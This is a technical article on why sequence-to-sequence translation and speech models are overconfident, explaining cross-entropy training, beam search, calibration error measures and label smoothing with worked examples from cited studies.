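# Overconfidence in sequence-to-sequence models and label smoothing as a remedy

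## How sequence-to-sequence models are trained and decoded

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and produces another, usually of a different length. For example, it can turn a recording into text or translate a sentence into another language. The model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These models are often overconfident, meaning that the probabilities they assign to their predictions are higher than the rate at which those predictions are correct. Label smoothing, a common remedy, changes the training targets to give a little probability to tokens other than the correct one.

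In *Machine Translation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the whole process with a short Spanish sentence, *Llegó la bruja verde* (*The green witch arrived*). The Spanish sentence puts the verb first and the adjective last, so translating it word by word would give "arrived the witch green".

### Encoder, attention and decoder

The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the output from them. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes an early design in which one recurrent network read the whole source sentence and turned it into a single representation of 8,000 numbers. A second network generated the translation from that representation.

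Earlier encoders compressed every source sentence, whatever its length, into one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck and had their encoder keep one vector per source word. In their method, called attention, the decoder scores every source position for relevance before producing each target word, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. When the decoder is about to produce "green", most of the weight should fall on *verde*, even though *verde* is at the far end of the Spanish sentence. The weight can also be spread over several words. When their model translated "the man" as *l'homme*, it used both English words to choose the article, because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

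Jurafsky and Martin still describe the encoder-decoder as the standard architecture for translation, though it is now built from transformers, which apply attention in every layer. Speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper use the same architecture but take sound as input. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe this input as one vector of acoustic measurements for every 10 milliseconds of sound. An average word in conversation spans about 25 of these vectors, so the network usually shortens the sequence before encoding it. The decoder may then output a transcript such as "It's time for lunch!" letter by letter.

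### From scores to the probability of a sentence

At each step the decoder computes a raw score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores l into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The softmax turns the model's token scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Dividing all the scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax makes the distribution flatter when T is above 1 and sharper when it is below 1. Entropy, H = −Σ_k p(k) log p(k), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

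Suppose that after "the green" only three tokens are in play, "witch" with a score of 2, "mage" with 1 and "sorceress" with 0. With natural logarithms the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Temperature | witch | mage | sorceress | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

The order of the tokens never changes, only the distances between them.

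The chain rule of probability then gives the whole output y a probability given the input x, as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Jurafsky and Martin give invented probabilities for each token in the translation "the green witch arrived". Converted from logarithms, they are 0.4 for "the", 0.5 for "green", 0.6 for "witch", 0.7 for "arrived" and 0.8 for the end token, with which the model ends its output. Their product, about 0.067, is the probability of the whole translation. It must include the end token because, as Sutskever and colleagues explain, that token lets the model define a distribution over outputs of every length. Without it, the model could not compare "the green witch" and "the green witch arrived" as finished translations.

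### Training on the reference

Training uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, called references. The usual loss at each step is the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and the model's distribution p, −Σ_k q(k) log p(k). The standard target is a hard target, which assigns probability 1 to the reference token and 0 to all others. The loss then reduces to −log p(reference token), the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and lower values are better. The five tokens in the example sentence have NLLs of 0.92, 0.69, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.22, which sum to 2.70 and average 0.54 per token.

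If the model raises the probability of "witch" from 0.6 to 0.9, the third term falls from 0.51 to 0.11. With a hard target, that term doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words, even though "mage" is a better guess than "aardvark". Label smoothing changes only q in the formula.

During training, the decoder predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model gives "mage" a higher probability than "witch" as the third word, it predicts the fourth from "the green witch". At decoding time there is no reference, so the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives it as the reason to examine a model's probabilities on text it has generated itself. A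 partial remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin mention for speech, is to sometimes feed the decoder its own prediction during training, for example at one step in ten.

NLL is computed from the model's probabilities, but users see only the output text, which is scored with other metrics. BLEU, long the usual metric for translation, measures what fraction of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a human translation. For "the green witch came", the fractions are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0/1. BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, takes the geometric mean of the four resulting fractions and applies a penalty if the output is too short. Papers report it on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

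Speech recognition uses the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference. If a system transcribes "it's time for lunch" as "it's time for a launch", it has inserted one word and substituted another. The reference has four words, so the WER is 50%. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the best error rates around 2023–24 were about 1.4% on clean audiobooks and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties.

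BLEU and WER don't measure a model's confidence. Two models that output the same sentence get the same score, even if one gives the word "witch" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.99.

### Direct models and the noisy channel

Older recognisers and translation systems split the problem differently. They started from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

The input is fixed, so p(x) is the same for every candidate and drops out. This leaves the channel model p(x | y), which measures how likely the Spanish sentence would be if the English one were the original, and the language model p(y), which measures how plausible the English is by itself. The name "noisy channel" comes from treating the Spanish sentence as an English message that was distorted in transmission.

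A sequence-to-sequence model is discriminative, meaning that it learns p(y | x) directly. According to Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, this lets the model concentrate on the most informative features of the recording but makes it more likely to overfit to those few features.

Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Neural Noisy Channel* that a noisy channel model's outputs must account for the input, whereas a direct model can learn to rely on a highly predictable opening and neglect the source. Unlike a direct model, the noisy channel also has a separate language model that can learn from plain text, which is far more plentiful than transcribed speech or translated sentences. Their neural version beat a direct model at summarising sentences by 0.7 points of ROUGE-1 (a word-overlap score)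 with one million training pairs and by 0.3 with 3.8 million, so the benefit seems to shrink as paired data grows.

Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, used a channel model and a language model to re-rank a direct model's German-to-English translations, which raised BLEU from 34.5 to 37.7. Adding only the language model raised it to 36.0, so about half of the gain came from the language model, which was trained on 193 million extra English sentences. Channel models take more computation because they need a separate pass through the network for each candidate word, while a direct model obtains probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one pass.

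### Greedy decoding and beam search

A trained model can score any given output, but finding a good one is a separate problem, called decoding. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence even when the vocabulary is only "yes", "ok" and the end token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "yes" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "ok" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "yes", but the most probable next word then has only 0.4, so it produces "yes yes" with probability 0.20. The sequence "ok ok" has probability 0.28, because a second "ok" has probability 0.7 after the first.

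Checking every possible output would avoid this, but there are too many. Stahlberg (2019) notes in *Neural Machine Translation* that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible outputs of twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Dynamic programming, the classic shortcut, doesn't apply either, because it relies on merging partial outputs that share a recent history, and here each prediction depends on everything written so far.

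Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, called hypotheses, and drops the rest. With a beam width of 2 and Jurafsky and Martin's numbers, the witch sentence goes as follows:

1. The two best first words are "the" (0.4) and "arrived" (0.2).
2. The search extends both with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best two results, "the green" (0.20) and "the witch" (0.12). "Arrived the" (0.10) drops out.
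3. The survivors are now "the green witch" (0.12) and "the witch arrived" (0.108).
4. "The green witch arrived" has 0.084. "The witch arrived" takes the end token at 0.065, so the search sets it aside as complete and carries on with one place in the beam.
5. "The green witch arrived" takes the end token at 0.067, and the search is over.

The full translation has a probability of 0.067, and the one missing the adjective has 0.065. The gap is small because each extra word multiplies the probability by another factor below one, which favours short outputs. In practice, programs add the logarithms of these factors, because products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately.

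Beam search does not guarantee the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often it fails by comparing it with an exact search. Their exact search abandons a partial output once its probability falls below that of the best complete output found so far, which is safe because adding tokens cannot raise the probability. The method is too slow for everyday translation, but it worked on a test set of 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable output for 57.7% of them. However, for 51.8% of the sentences the most probable output was an empty translation, consisting of the end token alone, and exact search lowered BLEU from 30.3 to 2.1. A search that finds the most probable output more reliably therefore does not necessarily produce better translations.

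Jurafsky and Martin give 5 to 10 as the usual beam width for translation, though a much narrower beam is often enough. When Sutskever and colleagues averaged the predictions of five models, widening the beam from 1 (greedy decoding) to 2 raised the BLEU score from 33.0 to 34.5, and widening it to 12 raised the score only to 34.8.

Chorowski and Jaitly saw a similar pattern in speech recognition in 2016 and treated it as a sign of a problem. Their model transcribed recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* one character at a time. It put most of the probability on a single character at each step, so the search had to consider only a few hypotheses to find the most likely transcript. This confidence also left little variety among the transcripts in the beam. If the model gives "witch" a probability of 0.99 after "the green", every other spelling starts out at most 1/99 as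 likely, and a wider beam adds few serious alternatives. Chorowski added in a workshop abstract, *Improving sequence to sequence models for speech recognition*, that very narrow beams often gave the best results and that widening the beam sometimes made them worse.

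## Why training makes the predictions too sharp

Chorowski and Jaitly traced the confidence of their speech recogniser to the cross-entropy loss. With a hard target, the loss on a character is lowest only when the model puts all its probability on the reference character. Even sensible alternatives, such as the letters of a word that sounds the same, must then get zero probability.

### The gradient of the loss

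Training changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score therefore shows which way training pushes that score. The logarithm of a softmax probability is log p(k) = l_k − log Σ_j exp(l_j). Substituting this into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the target probabilities q add up to one, gives

L = log Σ_j exp(l_j) − Σ_k q(k) l_k

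Differentiating the first term with respect to l_k gives exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j), which is p(k). The second term gives −q(k). The gradient is the prediction minus the target:

∂L/∂l_k = p(k) − q(k)

In the earlier example, "witch", "mage" and "sorceress" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the reference is "witch", the gradients are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "witch" goes up and the other two go down.

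Training keeps adjusting the scores unless the predicted distribution p equals the target distribution q. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, points out that p can never equal a hard target, because a softmax over finite scores cannot give any token a probability of exactly 1. The model can only get closer by making the reference token's score much larger than all the others.

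Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and all 31,999 wrong ones have the same score. If the reference token's score is higher by g, its probability is p = exp(g) / (exp(g) + 31,999), so g = log 31,999 + log(p / (1 − p)).

| Probability of the reference | Score gap | Loss | Gradient on the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.6 | 0.11 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 15.0 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
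| 0.9999 | 19.6 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

The loss falls at every step, so training has a reason to widen the gap however wide it already is.

A network can widen the gaps between its scores without learning anything new about language. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. In the "witch" example, doubling raises the reference probability from 0.665 to 0.867 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Doubling lowers the loss only when the reference already has the highest score. If the reference were "mage", the loss would rise from 1.41 to 2.14. The training examples that the model gets wrong therefore limit how large the scores grow, but this effect weakens as the model fits more of its training data.

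The choice of loss seems to affect the size of the scores. In a small-scale test, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that networks trained with cross-entropy had score vectors about 15 times as long as those of networks trained with squared error.

### A sound loss and too little data

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, found that five of six published translation models were overconfident even when given the correct preceding tokens. This surprised them because cross-entropy should not cause overconfidence. A standard result in statistics is that, with unlimited references, the true probabilities minimise the average loss.

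The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score is the model's probability for that word minus the target probability. Suppose that 60% of translators would follow "the green" with "witch" and 40% with "sorceress", and that the model currently gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Over many translations, the average target for "witch" is 0.6, so the average gradient is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and training lowers the score. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability for "witch" is 0.6, where it is 0.67 instead of the current 0.98. But if the training data contain only one translation, and it uses "witch", the target is 1. The gradient is then −0.1, so training raises the score even though the probability is already too high.

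Translation models are nearly always in this second case. Each prediction depends on the whole source sentence and the words written so far, so a context recurs only if the same source sentence appears again with a translation that begins the same way. This happens with stock phrases but rarely with anything longer. The data doesn't include the other translations a person might have written.

In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) worked out where gradient descent ends up in a simplified case, a linear output layer on fixed representations of the context. If the layer is flexible enough to fit the data, the score differences between tokens that followed a context converge to the logarithms of their frequency ratios. For a 60:40 split, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap between these tokens and those that never followed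 the context would have to be infinite, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Thrampoulidis considers it practically impossible for every context in ordinary text to have a single continuation, because an opening like "She is excellent at her role as a" appears with many different endings. In sequence-to-sequence models, the context also includes a source sentence, which removes most of that repetition.

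*Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) describes peaked predictions as a common sign of this kind of overfitting. The paper's translation models trained without a penalty on low entropy had a normalised entropy of only 0.10 to 0.15 on test data. Low entropy doesn't prove overconfidence by itself, since many tokens really are almost certain given the earlier ones.

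Small samples can also sharpen predictions by chance alone. Suppose the truth is an even split between two words, but half of all possible training samples produce a model that gives the first word a probability of 0.9, and the other half produce one that gives the second word 0.9. The models are right on average, but each is too sharp. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure sharpness as the probability that two random draws match, which is 0.82 for each of these models and 0.5 for the truth. They show that the expected excess over the truth is the sum of three terms. Two of them, the variance between models and their squared average error, are never negative. The third depends on how the average error aligns with the true distribution and can be negative.

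Finite data can also leave a model's predictions too flat. When Skobelev and colleagues trained small transformers from random initialization, the models trained on the smallest samples were too flat and most of the others were too sharp. They also fine-tuned four language models on answers to opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the models' answers to a typical question were about as varied as people's.

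*SED-SFT* (2026) attributes the sharpness to cross-entropy itself, which it says drives a fine-tuned model towards the single path in its training data. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the loss is the same but the targets are very different. The surveys recorded many people's answers to each question, while a typical fine-tuning set, like a typical translation corpus, has one answer per input.

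### Repeated passes over the same data

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small image transformer to tell cars from trucks. One run used the same 10,000 images 100 times, and another used a million different images once each. Both runs used the same architecture and processed the same number of images.

When the model trained on fresh images, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, stayed low on test data throughout. With repeated images the ECE also started low, and it was below 0.05 when the model still got more than 20% of test images wrong. Later the model made most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or above, and its ECE climbed towards its error rate, because the two are equal when a model is 100% confident about everything. The model was as confident about new images as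 it was about the 10,000 training images, where its confidence was justified because it got nearly all of them right.

This is strong evidence that overconfidence can come from fitting a limited sample, though only for a two-way choice between pictures. Recent results on language models also support this. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that extra passes over the same training set raised calibration error on test data. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model that had memorised too much of its fine-tuning data had an ECE of 0.204, against 0.145 for a normally trained one.

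People keep training past this point because it often improves the output. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that memorised their training examples almost perfectly after 16 passes. Their training loss approached zero and their loss on held-out data rose substantially, yet they became steadily more accurate on reasoning problems. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model trained for 64 passes over its data, and suggests overconfidence as an explanation.

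Suppose a model makes 100 choices between two words and gets 90 right. If its confidence is 0.9 each time, its average loss is 0.33. If its confidence is 0.999 and it still gets 90 right, the loss is 0.69, almost all of it from the ten mistakes. The loss doubles with no change in accuracy, so accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse.

The stopping rule may then explain why some networks are overconfident and others aren't. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested large language models, which are trained with the same next-token loss but have no separate encoder. For each question they sampled 50 answers and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were nearly all well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. The argument is that if a model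 is 70% confident on some questions and right on 60% of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce its test loss, so a model whose test loss can't be reduced by such a simple adjustment must be calibrated.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out data rises, while people who train classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training past that point. Chorowski and Jaitly also went by error rate, reporting results from the point in training with the lowest word error rate on validation data.

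Stopping training at the lowest validation loss can still leave the probabilities somewhat miscalibrated. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities. When they trained an image classifier, the two errors reached their minima at different times, so the point with the lowest total loss was a compromise that still had some calibration error.

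### Model size

A common explanation for overconfident classifiers, which Kumar and Sarawagi repeat, is that large networks have enough capacity to overfit the NLL without overfitting the error rate. In 2020, *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* tested the effect of size on English-to-German transformers. The base model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with vectors of 512 numbers. A deep encoder or decoder had 24 layers, and a wide one had vectors of 1,024 numbers. All the models used label smoothing.

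| Encoder | Decoder | Parameters (millions) | ECE during decoding (%) | BLEU, beam width 10 | BLEU, beam width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 88 | 14.26 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Deep | Deep | 220 | 14.99 | 28.86 | 28.64 |
| Deep | Base | 145 | 14.28 | 29.09 | 29.29 |
| Wide | Wide | 264 | 16.09 | 28.66 | 28.42 |
| Wide | Base | 160 | 14.83 | 28.97 | 29.09 |

Enlarging both the encoder and the decoder raised the calibration error, and those models' BLEU scores fell slightly when the beam was widened. Enlarging only the encoder mostly avoided both problems and gave better translations. The paper attributes this to the decoder's more direct role in producing the output, which makes a bigger decoder more likely to cause miscalibration.

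That may be right, but the experiment can't settle it. The models with a large encoder and a base decoder also had 34% to 39% fewer parameters than those with a large encoder and a large decoder, and the experiment didn't include a model with a base encoder and a large decoder. The results cover one language pair, and deepening both the encoder and the decoder changed the ECE by less than one point.

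Model size alone is not enough to cause overconfidence. Carrell and colleagues found that an image transformer could be well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on its data. Nakkiran and colleagues found no clear link between size and calibration in base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that answered directly. Greater capacity probably contributes by making a limited training set easier to memorise.

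### Few features and a fading signal

Chorowski and Jaitly offered two more explanations in 2016 but tested neither directly. One is overfitting to a few informative features. If a single cue happens to separate two words in all the training recordings, the model can bring the loss close to zero using that cue alone. It may then be just as confident about a new speaker for whom the cue fails. This is plausible, but they state it as a risk and give no measurements.

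Sharp predictions also affect how the encoder learns. Every correction to the encoder passes back through the decoder's scores, and the gradient on those scores shrinks as the prediction improves. When the correct output has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it is at 0.5. A model that spells out its output can often guess the next letter from the ones before. After "the green wit", for example, it can confidently guess "c" without using the audio. The encoder then gets almost no correction at that step, even if it represented the sound badly.

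The shrinking gradient follows from the formula, but it is less clear whether it makes the encoder noticeably worse, because harder letters still produce large gradients. The gradient also shrinks only once predictions are confident, so it can't be what first makes them confident. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* makes the related argument that large score gaps make the model slower to adapt. The gradient on a score never exceeds 1 in size, so a gap that has grown over many updates can take many more to undo.

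### Exposure bias

Under teacher forcing, the decoder never continues from its own mistakes. Suppose the trained decoder writes "the green arrived" while translating the witch sentence. No reference for that sentence begins this way, so training did little to make the next-word probabilities reliable. Chorowski and Jaitly suggest that after such a mistake, a speech recogniser may skip words and jump to another part of the recording.

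For English to German, *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.39 points when the preceding tokens came from the reference and 15.83 points when they came from the model. Exposure bias probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because the researchers judged correctness differently in the two settings. With teacher forcing, a prediction is correct if it matches the next reference token. During decoding, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn the whole output into the reference. A good translation with a different word order can therefore contain many "errors", whereas teacher forcing returns the model to the reference wording after every token.

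A model can become overconfident without its predictions becoming sharper, if its accuracy drops while its probabilities stay the same. This is a more natural effect of unfamiliar prefixes than sharpening is. In long texts, a model's own output may flatten its predictions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier finding that the entropy at each step matched the model's loss early in a generated text, then rose as the text got longer. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the worst case, even a small next-token loss gives little control over the entropy of long outputs.

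Translations are shorter and tied to a source sentence, so they may drift less. Exposure bias explains confident mistakes during decoding better than sharp distributions. It can't explain the overconfidence that Kumar and Sarawagi measured, because their models always had the correct prefix.

### Attention and the end token

Kumar and Sarawagi looked for causes specific to translation and first found a problem with the end token. In one English-to-German model, only 60% of the end tokens predicted with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct. They suspect that such models lack a reliable signal of how much of the source sentence they have already translated.

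The second cause they suspected was attention. If the weights are split evenly between *bruja* and *verde*, the decoder receives the average of two vectors. That average may not show that the weights were split, so the decoder can still give one word a probability of 0.99. To check this, they compared steps with concentrated attention to steps with scattered attention, where the entropy of the weights was at least 1. Calibration error was higher with scattered attention in four of five models. The largest difference was in an English-to-Vietnamese model, with 13.0% against 9.0%. In the fifth model, the error was lower with scattered attention, 2.3% against 3.8%, except among the most confident predictions.

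Scattered attention and poor calibration are correlated, but difficult sentences could cause both. All five models were recurrent networks. Kumar and Sarawagi left out the transformer because each of its layers computes several sets of attention weights, and it was unclear how to combine them into one measure of uncertainty.

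## How to measure whether a model is overconfident

Testing a model for overconfidence takes many predictions and a rule for deciding which ones are correct. Researchers can check the next token the model predicts after a correct prefix, every token of an output it writes by itself, or the probabilities of whole outputs. The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

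The usual procedure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example one bin for confidences from 0.8 to 0.9 and another for 0.9 to 1. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

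The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With n_b predictions in bin b and N in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.060 |
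| 0.65 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.09. The formula takes absolute values, so the underconfidence in the last row adds to the total just as overconfidence would, and the ECE alone doesn't show which way a model errs. Subtracting the overall accuracy (0.74) from the average confidence (0.80) gives +0.06, which means the model is overconfident on average.

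The ECE also depends on the bins, so two papers that bin differently can report different values for the same model. If all 100 predictions went into a single bin, the ECE would be only 0.06, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. The ECE can also be low even when a small group of predictions is badly calibrated, so some researchers report the maximum calibration error as well, which is the gap in the worst bin (0.15 in the example).

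Ordinary ECE considers only the most probable token at each step. Beam search also compares the second and third choices, so Kumar and Sarawagi introduced a weighted ECE that covers the whole distribution:

weighted ECE = (1/L) Σ_b |Σ p(k) · (c(k) − p(k))|

Here L is the number of positions. The inner sum runs over every token probability p(k), at any position, that falls in bin b. The value of c(k) is 1 if token k is the reference and 0 if it isn't.

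Suppose a model translates ten similar sentences and each time gives "witch" 0.6, "mage" 0.3 and "sorceress" 0.1. The references contain "witch" six times, "mage" three times and "sorceress" once, so both kinds of ECE are zero. A second model swaps the last two probabilities. Its ordinary ECE is still zero, because its top word is right six times out of ten. In the weighted version, "mage" contributes 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02 and "sorceress" contributes 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.06. These fall in different bins, so their absolute values add up to 0.08. (Kumar and Sarawagi's own illustration contains a slip. They give one sum as 0.42, but it comes to 0.50, the same as for the distribution it should beat.)

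Neither number measures how good a model is. A translation model that ignored the source sentence and always gave each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language would be well calibrated, but its translations would be useless.

### Next-token predictions on correct prefixes

The simplest test uses teacher forcing on a test set. At each position, the tester records the model's most probable next token and its probability, and counts the token as correct if it matches the reference. The test needs no search and no judgement about what makes a good translation.

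The test measures how well the model predicts what a translator wrote, so "sorceress" counts as wrong when the reference has "witch", even if both are good translations. If 60% of translators would write "witch", a calibrated model gives it a probability of 0.6, and over many such cases that prediction is right 60% of the time. One reference per sentence is therefore enough if there are many sentences.

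Kumar and Sarawagi ran this test in 2019 on six published translation models, using bins 0.05 wide. The weighted ECE was 9.8% for an English-to-Vietnamese recurrent network, between 3.3% and 5.0% for four recurrent networks translating between English and German, and 2.9% for an English-to-German transformer. In the Vietnamese model's most confident bin, the average confidence was 0.98 and the accuracy 0.82. All five recurrent models were overconfident, while the transformer, the only one trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident. Label smoothing should reduce confidence, but the transformer also had a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothing.

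Two of the recurrent models gave likely tokens too much probability and unlikely tokens too little, while the transformer did the reverse.

A low overall ECE can also hide miscalibration on a single important token, such as the end token, which decides where the translation stops. In one English-to-German model, confidence in the end token could exceed accuracy by about 0.3, but in a 25-token sentence a gap of that size adds only about 0.012 to the ECE. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore plotted the end token separately, and later corrected it separately when they recalibrated the models. The recurrent models were overconfident about the end token, while the transformer was underconfident.

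Newer models still have problems with the end token. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, tested speech recognisers on recordings without speech, such as silence, music and street noise. The correct output for these recordings is empty, so the model should produce the end token first. A small version of Whisper produced words for 96.2% of 630 such clips.

Across six Whisper models, however, the end token's score was usually higher for a clip without speech than for one with speech. For a randomly chosen pair of such clips, the probability of this ordering ranged from 73% to 99.9%, depending on the model. The score therefore helped distinguish the two kinds of clip, but it was usually lower than the best word's score. Two other speech recognisers and two translation models, NLLB-200 and MarianMT, showed the same pattern.

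Adding a constant of 5 to the small Whisper model's end score cut the false transcripts to 24.3%, but also left 7.4% of the real speech clips with no transcript. The experiment doesn't yield an ECE because these are raw scores, not calibrated probabilities. It shows why a tester should look at the order of a model's scores as well as their size, since a score can rank cases well and still be too low or too high.

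In a first check by Kumar and Sarawagi, an older convolutional English-to-French model looked well calibrated on correct prefixes, unlike their six other models. They could not explain the difference.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) tested the same family of models with a more controlled experiment. They replaced every occurrence of ten words in the training data with one of two variants of that word, chosen at a fixed rate. When they sampled translations from the trained model, the two variants appeared at close to the rate in the data, whatever that rate was. Beam search used the more common variant too often. Since beam search looks for probable outputs, it will favour the more common variant even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, so word counts in its output are weak evidence about calibration.

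### Tokens in the model's own output

Testing a model only on correct prefixes doesn't show whether it is overconfident after a mistake. Measuring that requires letting the model decode from its own output, recording the probability of each token it chooses, and then deciding which tokens are correct. The last step is difficult because the output and the reference no longer line up position by position.

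*On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* labels each output token as correct or wrong using translation edit rate, the smallest number of edits that turn the output into the reference. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a phrase. If the output is "the green mage arrived" and the reference is "the green witch arrived", "mage" counts as wrong because it has to be replaced, and the other three words count as correct.

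The researchers trained transformers with label smoothing for English to Japanese, English to German and Chinese to English, on 1.9 million, 4.5 million and 20.6 million sentence pairs. As already described, the gap for English to German jumped from 1.39 points on correct prefixes to 15.83 on the model's own output. It also jumped for the other two language pairs. High-confidence tokens were overconfident, but many low-confidence tokens were underconfident. In a separate comparison of training methods for English to German, smoothing lowered the ECE on the model's own output from 20.75% to 14.26%. It also cut the share of overconfident tokens from 52.3% to 39.7%, but raised the share of underconfident ones from 10.1% to 14.1%.

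The edit-distance labels mark words in valid paraphrases as wrong. Two of the four words in "The green sorceress came" count as wrong when the reference is "the green witch arrived". If the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, it would look overconfident by 0.4, although a reader might accept the whole sentence.

Even a perfect model would fail this test. Suppose half of all translators end the sentence with "arrived" and the other half with "came in", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If it generates "came", it should give "in" a probability of 1 next. But half of the references have "arrived", and the test marks "in" as wrong against those. The model's confidence in "in" is therefore 1, while its measured accuracy is 0.5. The problem disappears on correct prefixes, because every reference that has "came" also has "in".

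The labels must therefore account for part of the large gap on the model's own output. They may also partly explain the finding that nouns, verbs and adjectives were more often miscalibrated than function words such as prepositions, because content words have more synonyms. They probably distort comparisons between models for the same language pair less, such as the comparison of models trained with and without smoothing, because they penalize both models equally.

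An omitted word has no token in the output to carry a label. If the model writes "the witch arrived" and leaves out "green", all three output words are correct. When the researchers studied types of error, they mapped omissions onto neighbouring output tokens and found that omissions were associated more with underconfidence than with overconfidence.

Human judges can replace the edit distance. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used translations in which annotators had marked the erroneous passages. They tested two large language models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translating from English into five languages. With token probabilities as confidence, the ECE averaged 15% for Aya23 and 10% for Llama3-70B. In a sample of Llama3-70B's translations, the miscalibrated tokens had probabilities that were too low, so the model was underconfident under these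 labels.

That result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, since these models have no separate encoder and are far larger and newer. But the change of labels alone could reverse the direction of the miscalibration. A person may accept both "witch" and "sorceress" as correct, while a calibrated next-token model has to divide its probability between them.

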